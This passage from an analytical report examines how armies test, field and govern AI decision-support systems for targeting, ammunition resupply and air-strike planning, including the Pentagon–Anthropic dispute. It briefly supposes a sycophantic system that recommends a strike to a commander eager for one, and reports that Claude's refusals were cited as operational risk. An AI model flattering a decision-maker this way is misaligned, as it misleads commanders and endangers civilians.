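The arithmetic also assumes that the errors are independent. Fifty-nine images of the same mislabelled tractor would provide little more evidence than one. If the army wants the same assurance for day and night images separately, it needs 59 wrong recommendations for each. If an update changes the system's typical mistakes, the army may have to start again.

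### What planted errors solve and what they distort

Planting errors shortens the work. With 60 planted errors among 240 correct files, an analyst could finish in 15 hours instead of 59. The testers also have the ground truth for the planted errors because they already know the right answers.

But one file in five now contains an error, instead of one in twenty, which will probably keep the analyst more alert than usual. The test may therefore measure the analyst's ability to check files rather than their performance on an ordinary night.

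Analysts who know about the planted errors may also reject too much, because they lose marks for missing an error but not for making a needless query. Testers can discourage this by counting wrongly rejected files against the analysts too, as long as they know this. If testers plant errors crudely, always changing the label but forgetting to change the date of the entry, analysts can pass by comparing dates.

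Planting errors at a low rate keeps analysts' behaviour closer to normal but loses most of the time that planting errors saves. With one planted error in every 100 files, an analyst who reviews 40 files a day would need 150 working days to see 60 planted errors, and the software may well have changed by then.

Planting errors in live work would be dangerous. If an officer missed a false nomination, it could lead to a real strike unless someone reliably removed it first. An officer who saw an obvious school in a real file might also assume it was a test and not report it. Exercises are safer, but officers know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

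### Pfaff's case for judging the whole arrangement

For software that proposes what to do next, Pfaff would assess more than error rates. He would also ask whether the people, software, data and procedures together fit the environment well enough to help commanders understand it and adapt. He proposes 13 measures in three groups.

| Kind of fit | What Pfaff would measure | A possible check in the brickworks case |
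|---|---|---|
| Representational | Accuracy at the right level of detail; resource demands and exposure to the enemy; flexibility; detection of anomalies; display of uncertainty; intelligibility | Can the staff tell what sensors saw from what the software inferred? |
| Inferential | Plausibility; coherence; fit with the current context; value as a guide to action | Does "ammunition store" explain the flour sacks as well as the trucks? |
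| Output and adaptive | Quality of decisions; response to feedback; ability to reconsider plans and goals | When a new image shows families, does the staff revise the file and consider waiting? |

To score plausibility, for example, staff would list competing explanations and judge how well each accounts for the evidence. They would repeat all the scoring in every decision cycle and track the trend. If staff gradually stopped considering alternatives, the trend might show it even though no single decision looked wrong.

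The measures appear to be untested. Pfaff offers them as what such metrics "could include" and suggests how to score some of them, but gives no pass marks and no results from a headquarters. In a first trial, two groups of assessors could score the same staff separately. If their scores differed widely, the scores would depend more on the assessors than on the staff. A second trial could test whether staffs with high scores make fewer mistakes in exercises with known answers.

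Some of the measures also bring back the problem they are meant to avoid. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged anomalies that are real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the software flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If software flags 50 sites, of which 40 are real anomalies, and misses another 40, its precision is 80 per cent, its recall is 50 per cent and its F1 score is about 0.62. Nobody can calculate the recall or F1 score without knowing how many sites the software missed. Pfaff also concedes that nobody can fully assess the quality of a decision until someone has carried it out.

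He also wants systems to achieve "cognitive resonance", Putnoki and Orosz's term for how closely recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A sycophantic system that recommended a strike to a commander eager for one would score well on this measure. The measure is safe only alongside others that reward the system for contradicting a commander who is wrong.

In a shorter commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff compares a good enough fit to a predator that catches just enough prey to survive. The comparison works for beating an opponent but poorly for protecting civilians, because a force could adapt faster than its enemy and still strike too many homes. Pfaff wants systems to account for legal and ethical limits, but none of his 13 measures separately counts harm to civilians.

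Assessing the whole arrangement could have exposed the lost note at Minab, which tests of individual officers would have missed. But it would not show whether a particular officer understands the software, so a force would still need individual tests to decide who may use it.

### Readiness levels and narrower claims

Browne and Bailey focus on the earlier decision of whether a system is ready for service. The Pentagon rates new equipment by technology readiness levels, from 1 (someone has observed the basic principle) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). Level 7 requires a prototype to be demonstrated in an operational environment, so a vision model could reach it during a summer exercise and still fail in snow. The levels also don't measure the quality of the training data or whether users know when to distrust the output.

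Browne and Bailey propose five additional criteria: alignment with the commander's intent, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Human readiness, which covers whether users understand a system's limits and how it can fail, comes closest to capability knowledge. Evidence for it could include exercises, surveys and certification in simulators.

They argue that existing tools make the framework feasible, but they report no trial on a real system. Their criteria also leave much to the assessor's judgment. A system must score "satisfactorily" on all five. They suggest training completion rates as one sign of human readiness, but an officer can complete a course and still wrongly believe that the software checks the age of its data. Their criticism applies best to programmes that treat a readiness level as proof of good performance, which the scale was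 not designed to provide.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. It promised "rigorous testing" of Agent Network, which makes it pressing to know how well existing test methods would work for agentic systems. To examine this, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents and identified eight assumptions behind them, for example that repeated trials are independent and that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. They conclude that agentic systems weaken all eight.

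They still think testers could support narrower claims once the methods mature. Testers may be unable to show that a planning system is safe in general, but they could define the tasks and conditions in which it may work, examine its steps and measure how much its answers vary from run to run. They could also verify that a separate program blocks any fire order an officer has not authorised. Each result would have an expiry date and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Users could learn these limited claims, and an instructor could test their knowledge of them.

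The review covers mainly American, British and NATO documents, so it may miss secret programmes that have already solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues interviewed a dozen or so experts, all from their own contacts. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of systems and methods, without running tests to confirm them. They also left human supervision for later research, partly because nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system appropriately without first measuring how it behaves.

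### What better testing could change

Better testing could largely remove the shortage of cases. An army could build a bank of several hundred old case files with confirmed answers, plant errors in it, and replace the files before officers memorized them. It could link every result to a model version and retest users on whatever an update changed. Comparing the system in service with a frozen copy of the original, on the same inputs, could reveal changes that no update explains.

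Independent testing and exercises could reduce the problems of secrecy and divided knowledge. Independent testers with security clearance could examine the full results and give users a short list of conditions in which to seek a second source. Exercises could test whether doubts are passed on within a headquarters. For example, the organisers could give an analyst a reason to distrust a label and check whether the commander hears of it before approving the strike.

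Progress in testing language models would depend on the task. Testers can prepare correct answers for translating a phone call or listing the units in an order. They can agree on rules for grading a summary, although deciding what matters remains a judgement. They would often have no correct answer to compare with a model's assessment of what the enemy intends.

Testers cannot find out how an untried plan would have turned out, or what a destroyed building contained if no evidence survives, and they cannot test the system against deceptions the enemy has not yet invented. In such cases, they can still check whether officers recognise that the system's track record does not apply, and whether those officers then look for other evidence, restrict the system's use or wait.

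## Bringing the systems into headquarters and doctrine

An army that has tested an AI-DSS still has to connect it to its own data, fit it into headquarters routines and decide who may use it for what. In their July 2026 study for CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worked out what this would take for two staff processes, resupplying ammunition and planning air strikes. The systems they describe do not yet exist, so the benefits are projections.

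### Ammunition for the guns

If software such as Maven helps artillery fire faster, the guns also run out of shells sooner. At present, staff keep them supplied in four steps:

1. They forecast how much ammunition the planned targets and the enemy's likely actions will require.
2. They collect reports from artillery units on stocks, consumption and expected needs over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.
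3. They check the reports, find out what the supply points hold and write the order by hand.
4. They plan the deliveries, which means finding trucks, crews and passable roads and agreeing the route with commanders whose areas the convoy will cross.

Much of the coordination happens by voice, email and chat. In the proposed system, Maven would base the forecast on the targets it already holds. Units would report their stocks digitally, which the Army's LOG TAK project is already trying to make possible. The software would keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send, and would plan deliveries on a live map of roads and threats.

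Suppose a battery has 200 shells and plans to fire 120 tonight and 150 tomorrow. Software that links the stock to the fire plan can order the missing 70 today. But if the battery has fired 60 shells since its last report, it needs 130, and the software will order too few.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Planning air strikes is a larger version of the same problem. A cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets, and each target needs a crew, a suitable weapon and an aircraft that can carry it, and often escorts and a refuelling tanker.

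| Stage | Hours before the flying day | How staff work now | What software would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into direction for the air force | Outside the study |
| Target list | 60 to 36 | Merge spreadsheets and slides from several commands | Keep one current list that all of them share |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Contact squadrons about weapons and crews, then assign aircraft across all missions | Show what is available and draft a schedule; people still choose the weapons |
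| Orders | 18 to 12 | Add call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling details | Write the orders for people to approve |

The largest projected gain is in allocation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to draft the schedule in minutes, which would reduce the work from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including review. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, but a 2024 Air Force manual describes much the same process and timeline.

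Faster scheduling would also help with late changes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American commander, General Tommy Franks, was repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had become urgent. Moving one aircraft to a new target can leave another mission without an escort or a tanker, and fixing that mission disrupts others. A computer can work through these effects much faster than a staff.

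The study states that software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but this total counts overlapping hours twice. Work on the target list starts 60 hours before the flying day, and the orders go out 12 hours before it, so the steps take 48 hours from start to finish. Even if software cut those 48 hours to zero, the 12 hours for guidance and the last 12 hours before the flying day would remain.

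Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their optimism on Maven's use in artillery targeting and on the software that FedEx, UPS and Amazon use to schedule deliveries. They acknowledge that UPS does not deliver under fire, so the parcel companies' experience shows that computers can solve very large scheduling problems, but not how well a schedule would survive enemy attacks. A fair trial would give two planning teams the same targets, give only one of them the software, and compare the time taken, the errors and the number of missions that could actually be flown.

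### Data in slides and local spreadsheets

In both cases, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a larger obstacle than writing the software. They give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. The software finds two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two available pilots. It cannot check whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile unless it receives the squadron's training records. Otherwise, someone has to ask the squadron before scheduling can continue.

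Similar gaps exist for shells, trucks, drivers, fuel and spare parts. The information is often kept in one unit's spreadsheet, notebook or slides, and the unit regards it as local administration. The military could adapt scheduling software that companies already sell, but the Army would have to supply the data itself, such as an up-to-date count of the shells in its depots. After converting the spreadsheets, it would need to keep updating that count because every fire mission changes it.

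Units are also reluctant to share data because they worry that others will misread it, find errors in it or overlook its limits. For example, a squadron might mark a pilot "current" to mean qualified to fly, and a planner elsewhere might think it means qualified to use the missile. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the people who keep the data to help connect it, so that its meaning is not lost.

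Senior officials have tried before to get the armed forces to share data. About twenty years ago, a Pentagon strategy review called for common data standards, and a 2021 memo did so again. The armed forces now share intelligence and the locations of their units much better, but have made little progress on sharing data about ammunition and crew qualifications. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to list its data and open access to it. Given that history, the order alone is weak evidence that the data will become available.

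New software must also fit in with older programmes, such as the one that has produced the Air Force's daily orders for decades, and with the contractors and budgets behind them. Staff routines have to change too. If software drafts a schedule in ten minutes but a general approves schedules at one daily meeting, the schedule still won't be approved until that meeting.

### Developing Maven with its users

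The XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven through repeated exercises in which officers, software engineers and evaluators worked together. Programmers call this approach DevSecOps (development, security and operations). Software is released in small, frequent steps, with users and security staff involved. For example, if officers had to retype coordinates during one exercise, engineers could remove that step and see at the next whether the change helped. This way of working let the corps recover from a first test that did not go especially well.

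The method takes the officers who know the targeting process best away from other work to explain it, and engineers need access to classified systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon's digital and AI office to fund extra data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, since the commands need resources to introduce such systems responsibly.

Frequent releases also make disciplined testing harder. In the earlier example, an analyst had to review ordinary files for about 59 hours to test convincingly whether they catch the system's errors. If the system were updated every two weeks, repeating the test each time would take about 1,530 hours a year, or 38 working weeks. A team would therefore have to decide which updates could change the software's recommendations or the way people read them, and retest only those. Developers have an interest in calling a change minor, so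 the evaluators should make that decision.

### CSET's five safeguards and their adoption

In its April 2025 brief, CSET recommends five safeguards for commanders:

- Set in advance when, where and in what context staff may use the system, and prepare them to change its settings as risks change.
- Train operators in what the system can and cannot do, and require those involved in lethal operations to pass an examination suited to their role.
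- Certify units regularly, and share data on performance with specialists who test the system continuously.
- Appoint a responsible AI officer in the unit, similar to a safety officer, to spread knowledge and report problems.
- Have that officer record the system's flaws and users' mistakes, as the services already do for other mishaps.

In the brickworks case, the first safeguard might let analysts rely on vehicle labels by day but require a second source at night. The last would keep a record of a wrong label even if nobody had acted on it.

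The public record does not confirm that the Pentagon has made any of the five a general requirement for AI-DSS. The best recent evidence is an October 2026 survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the project teams had taken "at least initial steps" towards six principles from a 2021 memo, which include verification and real-time monitoring. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

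Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. In 2023, the division that helps manage education on the principles had permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts. The GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. These figures cover one central office, so they do not show how many units have their own responsible AI officer.

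Evidence on incident records is indirect. A separate GAO review found that the Department of Defense was among several agencies that did not yet systematically collect lessons from buying AI, though these are not lessons about errors in combat. Stronger evidence is that Central Command could not say whether AI had been involved in the 2024 air strikes.

Britain has an arrangement closer to CSET's fourth safeguard. Its Ministry of Defence has Responsible AI Senior Officers, who published *Laying the Groundwork* in October 2025. Their seniority gives them authority over policy, while CSET wants officers in individual units, where an analyst can report a bad label the same day, and a force could have both kinds of officer.

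### American rules in 2026

The rules and announcements that apply to American AI-DSS differ in legal weight and in whether they cover decision support at all.

| Document or tool | Status in late November 2026 | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI memo, 2021 | Expected practice, but not a binding instruction | Yes, along with weapons |
| AI memo, January 2026 | In force | Yes, as part of all military AI |
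| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Approved but not public | Yes, including the choice of targets |
| Agent Network, June 2026 | Announced | It is a decision support tool |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Apparently still under revision | No, only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Contract terms for language models, October 2026 | In force | Only where a system uses a purchased language model |

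The January memo calls for an "AI-first" force in every part of the department. It also contains the order to open up data and the 30-day goal for bringing new models into service. These demands directly affect how quickly decision support arrives, but they don't address how officers should check it.

The revised targeting doctrine describes humans as initiating actions today, but a new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times. How much this would change depends on what counts as an action. An officer can still ignore a file on the brickworks that software opens without a request, but software that sends a fire order unless someone objects is effectively an autonomous weapon.

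The chapter also raises the possibility that future wars will require completely autonomous systems, but it does not by itself authorise them. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

In June the president directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Later that month the Pentagon announced Agent Network, the tool meant to present options to commanders, and said the tool would not select or strike targets on its own. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about how to govern such software agents. Although the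 tool leaves the decision to a person, it influences which choices that person is given.

A presidential memorandum released in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Officials were still revising the policy directive later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on Washington Post coverage. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

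Even a stricter directive would not cover target-nomination software unless the Pentagon widened its scope. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". Software that initiates an attack while a person watches could be classed as autonomous or not.

International rules have not filled this gap. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia pressed for changes to a draft text. Negotiators removed a requirement that a person verify military targets identified by AI before an attack, Adevărul reports. That requirement would have come closer to regulating target files than most weapons rules do.

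The October contract terms are narrower but could give users practical information. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that suppliers of language models may have to provide documentation, resources for users and a way to report outputs that break the government's principles on truthfulness and neutrality. A supplier has 15 working days to answer a formal notice. That may be soon enough to correct a recurring fault, but it is too slow to help an officer who has to approve a target within hours.

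### Security and sharing with allies

Putting a force's data in one place makes it more useful to the enemy as well as to the staff. One unit's request for shells reveals little, but the requests of every battery, combined with road and truck data, could show where the force plans to attack. The software therefore has to limit what each user sees without hiding what that user needs.

The Pentagon has also tightened its rules on writing software with AI. Guidance in force since September requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used. These records could help investigators trace a fault in a planning tool's code, but they do not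 include what the tool later recommended to an officer.

In a coalition, staff must remove information that a partner is not allowed to see. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that software could apply the release rules automatically and write a separate version of the air orders for each partner, or one version for all of them. This would save tedious work in every cycle, but a filter that removes too little may reveal a secret source, and removing too much may leave an allied pilot unaware of a restricted corridor.

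Allies can avoid some technical barriers by buying the same platform, as NATO did with a version of Maven in 2025. They still need to agree on what data to share and what their labels mean. A common platform also exposes them to the same supplier's faults and prices.

### Dependence on suppliers

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how quickly a force can lose access to a model. In July 2025 Anthropic was one of four companies to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, includes intelligence analysis and operational planning among the reported uses of the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic kept its exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March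 2026 under two separate laws.

In August a federal court in California struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law required only a reasonable finding of risk, not proof of hostile intent. The judges cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. They accepted the Pentagon's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

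The evidence of danger is disputed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

In late November, Anthropic was still asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and called the process a sham (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s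 Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings before.

Two days after the government's filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms bar use for "battlefield management applications". Such a ban would cover much of what an AI-DSS does and is far broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it requested. It is also hard to reconcile with the report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks collapsed. Michael said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities".

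If a supplier withdraws a model or the government bans it, officers lose a tool whose errors they may have learned to recognise, and contractors have to find every product that contains it. Having several suppliers protects against the loss of any one of them, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies in classified systems.

Changing the platform would be harder than changing a model, because the data connections, the displays and the staff's working habits are built around the platform. The GAO review of AI purchases lists protecting government data and intellectual property rights among the main difficulties. A force that owns its data in a standard format and has the right to move it can at least threaten to switch suppliers. It also needs staff who can work without the software while they wait for a replacement.

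### Fast fielding or testing first

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning software that does not do exactly what its users intend. He offered no estimate of either risk. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give more practical reasons for moving quickly. Users find faults that developers would not think to look for, and people who use the systems in real operations can then train others. Delay also keeps the errors of the current process in place, such as an outdated target list that still contains a protected site.

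The case for testing first is that users may form bad habits before anyone knows how the system fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that staff may assume the software "already cross-checks everything" and stop checking. Some personnel reportedly made a similar assumption before the strike on the school in Minab. Early fielding can also be hard to reverse. If a headquarters cuts its planning staff because software does the work, it may have too few people to plan by hand when the software fails.

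Which case is stronger depends on how soon an error becomes visible and who suffers from it. Ammunition resupply is a good candidate for early fielding, because a depot can count its shells and staff can compare the software's order with their own before sending it. A shortage at the guns can still get people killed, so staff should make this comparison before they rely on the software, but it would take days rather than years. Air planners could likewise let software draft a schedule alongside theirs for several cycles before any crew flies the software's version.

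Target nomination is a poor candidate for a live trial. A false target file can kill people who had no say in the trial, and the headquarters may never learn that the file was false. Exercises with planted errors can expose some of these faults beforehand. A goal of fielding new models within 30 days leaves little time for such exercises, unless the new version starts with tasks where staff can check its work.
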